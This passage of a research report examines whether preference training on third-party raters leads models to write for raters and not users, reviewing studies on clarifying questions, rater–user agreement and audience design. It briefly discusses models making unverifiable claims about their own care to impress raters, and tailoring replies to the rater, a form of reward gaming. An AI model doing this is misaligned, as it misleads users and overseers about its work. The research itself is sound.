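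Asking fewer clarifying questions is another sign, since a question only helps the user in a later turn, which the rater may never see. Models rarely ask them. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found in real chat logs that people were three times as likely as models to clarify something and sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway. Between 80% and 95% of responses contained only an answer, though Claude models asked more often than others.

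The evidence that preference training reduces grounding acts, such as follow-up questions, clarifying questions and acknowledgements, is mixed. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had models write the expert's next turn in human conversations about teaching, emotional support and persuasion. The models' turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. Shaikh and colleagues concluded that preference training erodes such acts. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20% of a Mistral model's turns before preference training to 16% after it, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% and clarifying questions stayed below 1%. The clearest decline in that comparison was in how closely the timing of the acts matched the human experts'.

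Users may also be better served by fewer questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scored models on whether they found out what a user meant, and penalised every extra turn. K2-Think V2 succeeded fairly often but scored badly because it took too many turns, whereas GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score. Questions can also do less obvious harm. In an experiment with 180 participants, *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people agreed with a faulty paragraph 66% of the time if the model had first asked clarifying questions, and 57% of the time if it hadn't. Those who had been asked questions also noticed fewer of the errors. A test should therefore count only the questions whose answers would have improved the result enough to outweigh the harm of asking.

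A rater who starts reading in the middle of a conversation will find a reply easier to follow if it restates the question and defines its terms again. Users may want this too, for example to paste the reply into an email. Many requests also make sense without the earlier messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) classified 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn chats as self-contained. Restatement would therefore be a sign of writing for the rater only when the user's message plainly depends on earlier ones and the user has no need to pass the reply on.

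A model's remarks about its own conduct, such as "I checked each figure carefully", could impress a rater who is scoring care or honesty and has no time to verify them. But users also need to know what a model did, especially when it has edited files out of their sight. Such remarks are better evidence of writing for the rater when they describe work the user watched, or offer assurances that give the user nothing to act on.

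Finally, a model might make weak use of shared history because a third-party rater is less likely than the user to notice when a reply ignores something settled twenty messages ago. Another possible explanation is that much of the history doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries and found that its new replies were often about as good or better. Models can also rely too much on their earlier replies. In one chat, a user asked for one data-plotting method in place of another, and the model kept a setting from the old code that broke the new code.

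But GPT-5 judged quality in that study, reading the conversations as a third-party rater, and it may have missed lapses that the users would have caught. A better test would have the user state a fact early in the conversation, make a later answer depend on it, and have the same user judge that answer.

### When the gap closes

Training on raters gives the same optimum as training on users if, for each prompt, $v_R$ and $v_U$ differ by the same amount on every reply. This is the case, for example, when raters have the user's knowledge and goals. In the worked example, the result would be the same for both groups if only 5% of raters needed the explanation.

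Raters who lack that background can still rate well by judging from the user's position. A rater who has never heard of *Unsong* can see that the user raised it and mark the explanation down. But in the example, the explanation's average value stays positive until about 72% of raters judge perfectly on the users' behalf, assuming the rest judge by their own needs.

The conversation also has to contain evidence of what the user knows. A model trained on users' average values would explain only 9% of the time, so most of the 5% of users who need an explanation wouldn't get one. If the conversation showed which users needed one, the same training would lead the model to explain almost always to them and about 5% of the time to everyone else.

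Developers can help raters take the user's place. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method in which annotators choose between a question and a direct answer only after simulating how the conversation would continue. Each annotator has an intended answer and prefers whichever reply leads to it. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* did this to a lesser extent. Its three annotators read instructions for arranging a clip-art scene, and had to choose the next move themselves while deciding whether to ask for clarification.

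Another approach leaves the raters as they are and corrects for what they can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of their toy tasks where ordinary training had failed, and the corrected training found the best behaviour in three. However, they gave the learning method an exact account of what the simulated rater believed, which no developer has for real people.

All of this assumes that raters have settled values to compare with users'. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters sometimes have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. Even raters with stable opinions may take "helpful" to mean informative, comforting or practical. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A disagreement between raters and users may therefore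 partly reflect unstable ratings, and researchers should measure how consistent each group's judgements are before attributing the disagreement to different preferences.

### Whether raters are meant to stand in for users

The argument so far assumes that value to the user is the right target. Coyne's three roles for raters (extension, evidence and authority) allow other targets, and each role calls for different raters.

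If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, the developer should hire people who think like its designers, and it can overrule the raters freely. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences".

If raters supply evidence, who the developer should choose depends on what the evidence is about. Judging a fact, such as a safe dose, requires people with relevant knowledge, while a representative sample is better for learning a community's standards, such as what people find offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category.

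Coyne compares raters who have authority to a "mini-legislature", which suits political controversies, where reasonable people keep disagreeing. In that case, removing raters for disagreeing with the designers would defeat the purpose of giving them authority.

If OpenAI's designers wanted the model to explain obscure references to everyone, raters who rewarded explanations did their job, even if users found the explanations tiresome. But Coyne allows that designers may want to track someone else's preferences. If a developer wants the model to give each user what that user needs, raters fail by the developer's own standard when they reward an explanation because they needed it themselves. Making the raters representative of the public wouldn't fix this, because most people haven't read *Unsong* and would still misjudge a conversation between the model and someone who has.

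Coyne also warns that vague instructions leave raters unsure which role they have. Some may then judge by company policy and others by their own taste, and the reward model learns a mixture of the two. Coyne proposes collecting separate ratings for each quality, from raters in the role that suits it. Coyne would leave style, such as an excited or neutral tone, largely to the designers, because no fact settles it and the developer has a legitimate say in how its product talks. This argument is less convincing for how much a reply explains, because the amount of explanation can clearly serve the user better or worse.

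### Good reasons to depart from what users approve

Users' approval isn't a perfect target either. A user may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and training on users' approval can produce sycophancy. On a question about a medicine's dose, for example, the judgment of a rater who knows pharmacology should count for more than that of a user who doesn't, even if the user is less satisfied with the answer.

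The case is strongest for safety, where what the user wants may harm others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's early data, on the harmlessness comparisons, or on both. They tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary requests. The model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time and kept most of the ability to pick the more helpful reply.

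Other departures are harder to judge. Yousefi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs for quitting smoking in 22% of its replies to invented teenagers and 88% of its replies to middle-aged users. US regulators haven't approved these drugs for adolescents, so not naming them may be right even if a teenager would like to know. It may also be overcautious, since the US panel that reviews preventive care found too little evidence about treating adolescents, rather than evidence of harm.

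In all these cases, the reason for overriding the user would still hold if the rater knew everything the user knows. In the worked example, by contrast, raters would no longer reward explaining if they had read the novel.

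## Do participants and outside readers rate the same conversation alike?

The worked example used invented values for raters and users. Several research teams have measured the real difference by asking people to rate a conversation they had just had, then asking third-party raters (outsiders) to rate the same conversation from a transcript or recording. If outsiders can stand in for participants, the two sets of scores should correlate.

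Most of these studies report a correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means one doesn't help predict the other, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

### Chatbot conversations rated twice

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, used 1,920 existing conversations between paid workers and four chatbots older than ChatGPT. Each worker had acted out an emotional situation over six turns, then scored the chatbot overall and on qualities such as empathy and politeness. Svikhnushina and Pu gave each transcript to three new workers, who answered the same questions, and also had GPT-4 score the transcripts.

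Conversation by conversation, the outsiders' scores correlated only 0.32 with the participants' scores. GPT-4, which had detailed instructions, reached 0.59.

The outsiders' scores matched the participants' much better once Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the scores for each chatbot. The outsiders' averages correlated 0.97 with the participants', and GPT-4's correlated 0.99. But with only a few averages to compare, a single chatbot that everyone rates very differently from the rest can produce a correlation this high almost by itself. In the outsiders' scores, only one chatbot stood out clearly. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the averages, was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for the outsiders, too low to be statistically significant with so few points.

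Averaging outside readers' ratings might therefore correctly show a company which of its chatbots people like best. Preference training requires more than accurate averages, because it uses judgments of individual replies.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) used newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Thirty-nine workers held 314 conversations of about ten turns each, half about an emotional experience of their own and half about a factual topic such as the piano. Afterwards they rated how much they had liked the conversation and how closely the chatbot's style resembled theirs. The two ratings correlated at 0.75 in the emotional conversations and 0.67 in the factual ones.

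Outsiders then rated 96 of the conversations, with three raters per conversation, and were told to judge as if they were the users. Their ratings of stylistic similarity had no clear relation to the users' own similarity ratings (correlations of −0.28 for emotional conversations and 0.01 for factual ones) or to how much the users had liked the conversation (−0.19 and 0.19). How much the outsiders liked a conversation correlated with how much the users liked it at 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for factual ones, and only the second correlation was statistically significant.

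In one of these conversations, a user wrote fairly formally about preparing a tax return, and the chatbot answered with "Ah, taxes!" and "huh?" Later the user became more casual, writing "Oh I don't know". The user gave the chatbot 2 out of 5 for similarity of style, while the outsiders gave it an average of 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adapt to the chatbot, whereas the outsiders noticed how alike the two sounded by the end.

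With about 50 conversations of each type, any of these correlations could easily be off by 0.2 or more. The figures of 0.75 and 0.67 may also exaggerate the importance of style, because a worker who enjoyed the conversation may have given high marks to everything on the form. Still, the outsiders evidently did not see the chatbot's style as the users had, even though they were told to imagine being the user, much as OpenAI told its contractors to infer what the user intended.

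### What outsiders miss

A transcript leaves out tone of voice and facial expression, so outsiders might agree more closely with participants if they watch a recording. Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023), in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, studied conversations in Japanese between members of the public and an animated character controlled by a hidden human operator. Five outsiders watched each video. For 60 of the participants, both the participant and the outsiders rated how much the participant was enjoying the conversation at each exchange. The correlation between their ratings averaged 0.43 but ranged from 0.01 for one participant to 0.79 for another. Some people evidently show their enjoyment much more than others do.

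After the conversation, participants and outsiders also filled in an 18-item questionnaire about rapport. Across 155 participants, their average scores correlated at 0.34. Agreement was highest on whether the conversation was unsatisfying (0.38) or engrossing (0.35), and lowest on whether it was friendly (0.13) or cooperative (0.07).

The outsiders also seemed to answer all 18 items from one general impression. A single scale from good to bad accounted for 79% of the variation in their answers, compared with 48% for the participants. Part of this difference may arise because Komatani and colleagues averaged the answers of five outsiders, which smooths out differences between individuals.

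In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found a similar halo effect when outsiders rated 200 conversations about films. Ratings of satisfaction, trust, accuracy and ease of use largely reflected a single judgment of overall quality. This is a problem for Coyne's proposal to collect a separate rating for each aspect, since an outsider may rate two aspects much the same.

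Users with real needs may care about things that people playing a role do not. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) studied 51 people at a university who brought their own questions to a search service. Human agents imitated an AI system and looked up the answers, producing 1,131 conversations. The users graded their satisfaction from 0 to 4, and outsiders later graded conversations from the user's point of view. The two grades were identical only a third of the time. Much of the mismatch was over whether a good conversation was "satisfactory" or "highly satisfactory", and treating these as one grade raised agreement to 62%.

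Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the user's and outsiders' grades were at least two apart. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied than the outsiders. Eight of these users thought the answers were too short and three thought they were too long. Two complained of slow replies, which someone reading the transcript later would not experience. One wanted more clarifying questions, and eight gave no reason. Some of the imbalance may be an artefact, since the median of three outsiders' grades is less often extreme than one user's grade. But most of the complaints were about how well the answer met a need that only the user had.

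One remedy is to show outsiders what the user said next. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowdworkers rate 100 film recommendations with or without seeing the user's next message. In one example, a user wants something light but thought-provoking. The system recommends *The Matrix*, which it describes as "delightful and heartwarming", and the user replies that this is not what they had in mind.

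When workers could see the next message, their median rating for usefulness fell from 70 to 56 out of 100. The correlation between their usefulness ratings and two experts' ratings of the user's satisfaction rose from 0.55 to 0.66. The workers agreed with one another no more than before, so the improvement probably came from the added information rather than from greater care. GPT-3.5 did not improve on the same task, where its correlation was 0.45 without the message and 0.41 with it.

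This experiment shows that a rater's verdict can change after seeing the user's next message, which InstructGPT's contractors never had. It doesn't show that the workers came closer to the users' own opinions, because the experts were outsiders too.

### Cases of closer agreement

Some studies have found that outside raters agree fairly well with participants. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) compared ratings of 128 calls to an automated phone service for bus information. The 38 callers rated their satisfaction during the calls. Experts, in this case advanced students of computer science and engineering, later listened to the recordings and rated them from the caller's point of view. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, and Ultes and colleagues recommended using expert ratings in general.

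The set-up made agreement easier. Every call started with the top score of 5, so both groups' ratings could only fall from there as things went wrong. Any listener can also easily hear such a service fail when it rejects what the caller says or repeats its prompt. A chatbot's reply can disappoint its user in ways that are much harder for an outsider to notice.

Public comparison sites provide evidence about language models on a wider range of questions. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes as a free website where visitors compare models. A visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. The votes feed a widely cited public leaderboard. These voters are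 participant raters, but they may have come to test the models rather than to get an answer they needed.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared visitors' votes with experts' judgments on a sample of the same conversations. Voters and experts agreed 72% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time for one pair of models and 89.8% for another. The paper attributes the 5 to 10 point lower agreement between voters and experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, reports a similar pattern. Excluding ties, voters and experts agreed 72% of the time and experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 56% and 59%.

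In 2024, experts disagreed with voters only a little more than they disagreed with each other. That is reassuring about large differences in quality. One of the comparisons was between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b, so one answer must often have been plainly better. But in preference training, the two replies usually come from the same model and are closer in quality, so the rater's own needs can influence the choice more. Where voters missed factual errors, the outside expert was the better judge of what would help the user, like the pharmacologist who rates an answer about a medicine's dose.

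A more recent comparison used PRISM, a collection of live conversations in which people scored replies from 21 language models. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had about nine outsiders read and score each of 200 PRISM replies. The outsiders' average score differed from the original users' by 0.41 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o scored the replies about 10 points higher than the users had.

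The outside readers and the users gave the same ratings on average. But Broukhim and colleagues compared only the averages, and two groups can have the same average and still disagree completely about which replies are good.

### How much of the gap is noise

Outside readers barely agree among themselves, so a low correlation between their ratings and participants' ratings doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups want different things. Svikhnushina and Pu measured agreement among outside readers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating.

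Haste may be part of the reason. Svikhnushina and Pu accepted 720 assignments and obtained three ratings for each of 1,920 conversations, so each assignment must have covered eight conversations. Workers spent an average of 7.6 minutes on an assignment, which is less than a minute to read each conversation and answer six questions about it.

Weak agreement is also common in other studies. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators judged which of two systems the user would find more satisfying, or whether they were about the same, and gave the same answer 47.4% of the time. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports that annotators in a pilot study struggled to rank reasonable replies consistently, so the researchers asked only whether each reply was reasonable.

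If outsiders can't predict one another's ratings, they can hardly predict the participants'. A standard formula from psychological testing shows how much random error weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_P \, R_O}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that would remain if nobody's ratings contained random error. $R_P$ is the reliability of the participants' scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences between conversations, and $R_O$ is the reliability of the outsiders' scores. Averaging over several outsiders cancels some of their errors. If one outsider has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ outsiders has reliability

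$$R_O = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Müller and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.30 for one person's satisfaction rating and 0.69 for the average of about five people's ratings. For ratings of how human the conversation felt, the figures were 0.12 and 0.41. Broukhim and colleagues found a reliability of 0.24 for one rater and 0.74 for nine.

In Svikhnushina and Pu's study, an alpha of 0.11 gives the average of three outsiders a reliability of about 0.27. The reliability of the participants' scores is unknown, because each of them rated a conversation only once. Suppose it was 0.8. Then the highest correlation anyone could have observed, even if both groups valued exactly the same things, is

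$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.27} \approx 0.47$$

Dividing the observed 0.32 by 0.47 gives a true correlation of about 0.7. Two groups with broadly similar opinions could therefore appear to mostly disagree if one group's answers were very noisy.

This estimate assumes that alpha is the reliability of a single outsider, that 0.32 is the correlation between the participants' overall ratings and the average of the three outsiders' overall ratings, and that the participants' errors are unrelated to the outsiders'. If the participants' reliability were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the true correlation would be about 0.79, and if they made no random errors, it would be about 0.62. Because alpha is so small, a slight error in it also matters. For example, an alpha of 0.15 would lower the estimate from 0.69 to about 0.61.

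The same calculation suggests that GPT-4 may have got a better result by scoring more consistently, without understanding the participants any better. If GPT-4's scores had no random error, their correlation with the participants' scores could have reached 0.89, so the observed 0.59 implies a true correlation of 0.66, about the same as for the human outsiders. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, human annotators also agreed more often with language-model judges (76%, excluding ties) than with one another (65%).

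Noise explains some low correlations less easily than others. The table applies the formula to several studies, with the participants' reliability always set at 0.8.

| Comparison | Observed correlation | Reliability of outsiders' scores | Highest possible correlation | Estimated true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svikhnushina and Pu, human outsiders | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Svikhnushina and Pu, GPT-4 | 0.59 | 1 (assumed) | 0.89 | 0.66 |
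| Numaya and colleagues, liking, factual topics | 0.35 | at most 0.50 | at most 0.63 | at least 0.55 |
| Numaya and colleagues, liking, emotional topics | 0.14 | at most 0.50 | at most 0.63 | at least 0.22 |
| Komatani and colleagues, rapport | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Komatani and colleagues' result is the hardest to explain as noise. The average ratings from their five outsiders had a reliability of 0.81 to 0.88 but correlated only weakly with what the participants reported. Even if the participants' reliability was as low as 0.5, the true correlation would be only about 0.52. The outsiders had formed a shared impression of how each conversation went that often differed from the participant's.

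Chu and colleagues tried to resolve the outsiders' disagreements with one another. The outsiders first reconsidered their grades alone, then again after seeing one another's, and finally met to discuss the cases they still disagreed on. Their kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from −0.13, slightly worse than chance, to 0.96. But their grades matched the user's in only 35% of conversations, up from 33%. When a user had graded two conversations differently, the outsiders ranked them in the same order as the user 71% of the time, both before and after the discussions.

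This is weaker evidence against the noise explanation than it may seem, because discussion doesn't cancel errors as averaging does. One confident person can win the others over to a mistake. Chu and colleagues noticed that an outsider who gave a lower grade than the other two had a fair chance of persuading them. The experiment does show that agreement among raters is a poor guide to whether they agree with users. Developers often rely on agreement among raters, as OpenAI did when choosing its contractors.

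### Random error and consistent differences

Random error and a consistent difference in what people value can produce the same low correlation, but they affect training differently. Suppose users would choose reply A over reply B 70% of the time. Raters who want the same thing, but answer at random in 60% of comparisons, would choose A 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead shrinks from 0.85 points to 0.32, so training still pushes towards A, but less strongly. More ratings would make that direction more certain.

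Now suppose the raters are careful but prefer something that B has more of, and choose A only 45% of the time. B then leads by 0.20 points. More ratings of this kind would make the reward model more likely to score the wrong reply higher.

The distinction is less sharp in practice because hurried raters may fall back on an easy cue such as length rather than answer at random. If many raters share that shortcut, it acts like a consistent preference. Broukhim and colleagues found that outsiders gave longer replies higher scores, and the effect was stronger when they read the replies than when they heard them. The researchers didn't test whether the original users favoured length as much.

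In Svikhnushina and Pu's data, the outsiders' ratings seem to differ from the participants' by more than random error. Participants rated the chatbots differently depending on whether they had acted out a positive or a negative emotion, but the outsiders' ratings showed no such effect. Random error alone should have weakened every pattern in the scores to roughly the same degree. The statistic for differences between chatbots fell from 258 among participants to 85 among outsiders, about a third of its size. A similar drop would have taken the statistic for positive or negative emotion from 43 to about 14, still a clear effect, but it fell to 0.9, about what chance would produce. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that acting out a feeling changed how a reply came across, in a way that readers of the transcript did not share.

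Questions may be another case, and one that matters more for chatbots. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with 398 people, who got to know a stranger by text chat. They secretly told one partner in each pair to ask either many questions or few. People liked their partner more when the partner asked many questions. According to an early manuscript of the paper, observers who watched a conversation without taking part did not show this preference.

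The manuscript's explanation is that people enjoy talking about themselves when asked a question and give the asker credit for that enjoyment, which an observer doesn't share. The manuscript also cites a similar finding that people thought someone more competent if that person had asked for their advice, but observers did not.

The published version, whose abstract covers three studies of live conversations, attributes the effect particularly to follow-up questions. Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalysed the paper's speed-dating study and came to different conclusions. Yeomans, Brooks and colleagues replied in *It helps to ask* that the reanalysis had tested the wrong variables. *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* later listed minor reporting errors that an independent audit had found, and stated that the paper's conclusions hold. The dispute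 was over speed dating, so none of this settles how far the result about observers can be trusted.

These conversations are also very different from exchanges in which a chatbot asks clarifying questions. People may enjoy being asked about their childhood for its own sake, whereas asking which version of a program they have is useful only if it improves the answer. If the difference in ratings does carry over, third-party raters would consistently undervalue questions, and training on their choices would make models ask fewer questions than users would like.

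Taking part in the conversation seems especially likely to affect ratings of emotional support. *HEART* (2026) compares how well people and language models provide such support. For each pair of replies, 15 independent annotators chose the one that felt more empathic or supportive, but the person in distress did not rate them. If the reply that comforts its recipient differs from the one that looks comforting to an onlooker, these rankings would favour the second.

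To test for such differences directly, researchers could have users and outsiders score the same replies, with enough outsiders per reply to average out most of the noise. They could then measure how much an extra question, a longer answer or an unneeded explanation raises or lowers each group's scores. The comparisons so far mostly measure whether the two groups' scores match, so they don't show whether outsiders would have rewarded Claude for explaining *Unsong* to someone who had just brought it up.

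## Experiments on whom models adapt their replies to

Users and outside readers often rate the same reply differently, but this affects chatbots' replies only if models learn the raters' preferences in training. Some researchers have told already trained models who will read a reply and measured how the replies change. Others have trained models while varying what the rater sees or when the rater judges, and compared the results.

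### Telling a model who its reader is

Isaacs and Clark (1987) showed that a New Yorker describing a picture of the city might say "Citicorp Building" to someone who knows the city and "the building with the slanted roof" to someone who doesn't. In *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs* (2025), Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5, using 80 photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco. In one condition, the user claimed to live and work in the city. In the other, the user lived in an isolated region outside the US and had never been abroad.

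All three models wrote more for outsiders than for locals. GPT-4o averaged 88 words for outsiders and 75 for locals, GPT-4-turbo 165 and 126, and Gemini 64 and 51. Proper nouns made up 3% to 4% of the words for locals but only 1% to 2% for outsiders. When the user asked for enough detail to draw the scene, the difference in length almost disappeared for GPT-4o and Gemini. This makes sense because someone drawing a building needs much the same details whether or not they know its name.

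The models explained less to the New Yorker than to the outsider, so they weren't always writing for an uninformed rater. But the user had stated the relevant fact outright. Text written for strangers to a place tends to be longer than text written for residents, and a model can reproduce that pattern from a phrase like "never been abroad" without working out what this reader knows.

People shorten their descriptions as a conversation goes on. Ryskin and colleagues then tested whether models do the same by having GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo describe the same set of pictures three times, in a new order each time. When the user's messages got shorter from turn to turn, so did the replies. By the second turn, GPT-4o wrote about 40 fewer words and GPT-4-turbo about 68 fewer. When the user's messages stayed the same length, the decline was smaller. With sixteen pictures instead of five, this decline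 disappeared, and GPT-4o's second reply was about 34 words longer than its first.

The shared history was much the same in both versions, so a model that kept track of it should have shortened its replies in both. Ryskin and colleagues conclude that the shortening mainly reflects alignment with surface features of the input. This is probably right, but the test is flawed because the shrinking messages also called for less information. In the last one, the model only had to say whether the order had changed, while in the constant-length version it had to explain how. The paper also prints identical estimates for the five-picture and sixteen-picture versions with shrinking messages, presumably a copying error, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

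Models may match the user's style without considering the user. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) suggests that this matching comes from pretraining, when a model learns to continue complete documents, many of them by a single author. A continuation in the same style is usually the right prediction. The model learns this tendency before any rater judges its replies, and in a chat it can look like attention to the user.

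### How a reward can choose the audience

A reward can determine whom a model writes for even if the model isn't told who is listening. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) borrowed a rule from the board game Dixit, where a player describes a picture and scores only if some but not all of the other players can pick it out.

Their speaker was a model that writes captions. Two listener models each received the caption and four pictures, and had to choose the picture it described. The listeners were identical except that the second saw altered pictures, which were blurred, grey or cropped to the top-right quarter. The speaker's reward was

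$$R = a_1 - a_2 - \lambda n$$

where $a_1$ is 1 if the first listener chose correctly and 0 if not, $a_2$ is the same for the second listener, $n$ is the number of words in the caption, and $\lambda$ is a small charge per word. The speaker did best when the first listener succeeded and the second failed. Singh and colleagues never told it how the listeners differed or gave it examples of good captions.

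The speaker still learned how the two listeners differed. When the second listener saw only the top-right quarter of each picture, the captions switched from the object there to the one at the bottom left, and the second listener's accuracy fell to chance. When it saw blurred pictures, which preserve colours but not shapes, "the yellow jacket with a black hood" became "a hooded jacket". When it saw grey pictures, the same caption became "yellow".

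In a control experiment, the speaker's reward depended on only one listener's success. In the cropped setting, the speaker's captions mentioned objects in both parts of the picture more often, with no preference for either. So the specialised captions came from including the second listener in the reward, not from practice at the game.

While writing, the speaker received only the picture, so it couldn't estimate who would read the caption. It had learned a habit in this report's sense, though an observer might easily have described it as cunning. A speaker that had learned to name colours on pictures of clothing also named them in everyday photographs, where the habit fitted badly. It overused "red" there, sometimes for pictures with no red in them.

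Training directly on everyday photographs made the captions worse, and both listeners identified fewer pictures than before. One caption went from "person, a cyclist, is pictured in his new bike" to "a red and white". The reward was for a larger gap in accuracy between the listeners, and that gap did grow, from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points.

Preference training is less extreme, since it leaves the user out of the reward but doesn't reward the model for confusing the user. The experiment is good evidence that a reward can shape language to fit a particular listener without any instruction, but weak evidence about how far this happens in chatbots.

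For comparison, Takmaz, Brandizzi and colleagues (2023), in *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, built a speaker that does estimate what its listener will understand. Each listener model was trained on one kind of picture, such as food or indoor scenes. It identified 83% of pictures of that kind and 19% of others, when guessing would give 17%. Before the speaker produced a description, a separate module predicted whether this listener would choose the right picture. If it predicted a wrong choice, the module adjusted the speaker's internal state and the speaker tried again. For a listener trained only on indoor scenes, the speaker changed "Green salad" to "Bookshelves in background".

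The speaker models of Takmaz and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues both produce captions worded to suit one listener. Only Takmaz and colleagues' model would change its wording if someone switched the listener after training, because it has a separate module for each type of listener. This difference wouldn't be visible from the captions alone.

### What preference training does to questions

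It is harder to establish whether ordinary preference training favours the rater, because the rewards come from many judgments at once. The best-studied case is how often models ask questions. Shaikh and colleagues found that models rarely ask the follow-up and clarifying questions that human experts do, and tried to identify which stage of training was responsible.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral, in two stages and saved ten versions from each. The first stage, imitation of sample answers, had no clear effect on how closely the timing of the model's grounding acts matched that of the human experts. During the second stage, preference training with DPO, a method that learns directly from choices between replies, the match got worse as training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three kinds of act. The trend was consistent,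 although the ten versions came from a single run and so are not independent tests.

A likely cause was in the preference dataset, UltraFeedback, where questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Training on these pairs would push a model away from asking questions, even if no one intended this. A language model judged the answers, so impatient human raters can't explain the difference.

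Shaikh and colleagues found a similar decline in another family of models, which other researchers had trained on human judgments. Grounding acts fell by an average of 12% after DPO and 7% after training with a reward model, and the match with human timing fell by about 40% in both cases. Some of those judgments came from Anthropic's early comparisons, in which workers rated replies in their own conversations, so third-party raters alone can't explain the decline.

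Asking fewer questions is one sign of writing for the rater. Shaikh and colleagues instead attribute it to judging one turn at a time, which would disadvantage questions even if the user did the rating.

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. With such an instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its turns in emotional-support conversations, up from 11% and well above the human supporters' 28%. The timing of its clarifying questions matched the supporters' slightly less well than expected by chance.

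These models were small or old, and they spoke as the expert in conversations between other people. Later work, including *Knowing but Not Showing*, suggests that newer models also rarely reply with clarifying questions. In a test published in 2025, GPT-4o did so for only 15% of ambiguous questions.

### Judging a reply by what follows

If single-turn judging is the cause, judging replies by the turns that follow should help. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* tested this on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. For each question, the researchers sampled several clarifying questions from a model and ranked them in two ways. One ranking used scores from an ordinary reward model, trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, that did not see any later turns. The other was based on whether the model's next reply gave simulated users the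 answer they wanted. The researchers then trained the same starting model on each ranking.

The table shows how well the final answers matched the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
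| Always asks, trained on the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Single-turn scores helped one model a little and made almost no difference to the other two. Scores based on the later answers improved all three by 5 to 7 points. Since both methods ranked the same candidate questions, the difference came from the ranking. The timing of the scoring may not be the whole reason, because the ranking by later answers used the correct answers, which the ordinary reward model didn't have.

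A second worry is that asking for clarification helped even on unambiguous questions, where there should have been nothing to clarify. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, and their replies could have hinted at it, even though the researchers discarded any reply that stated it.

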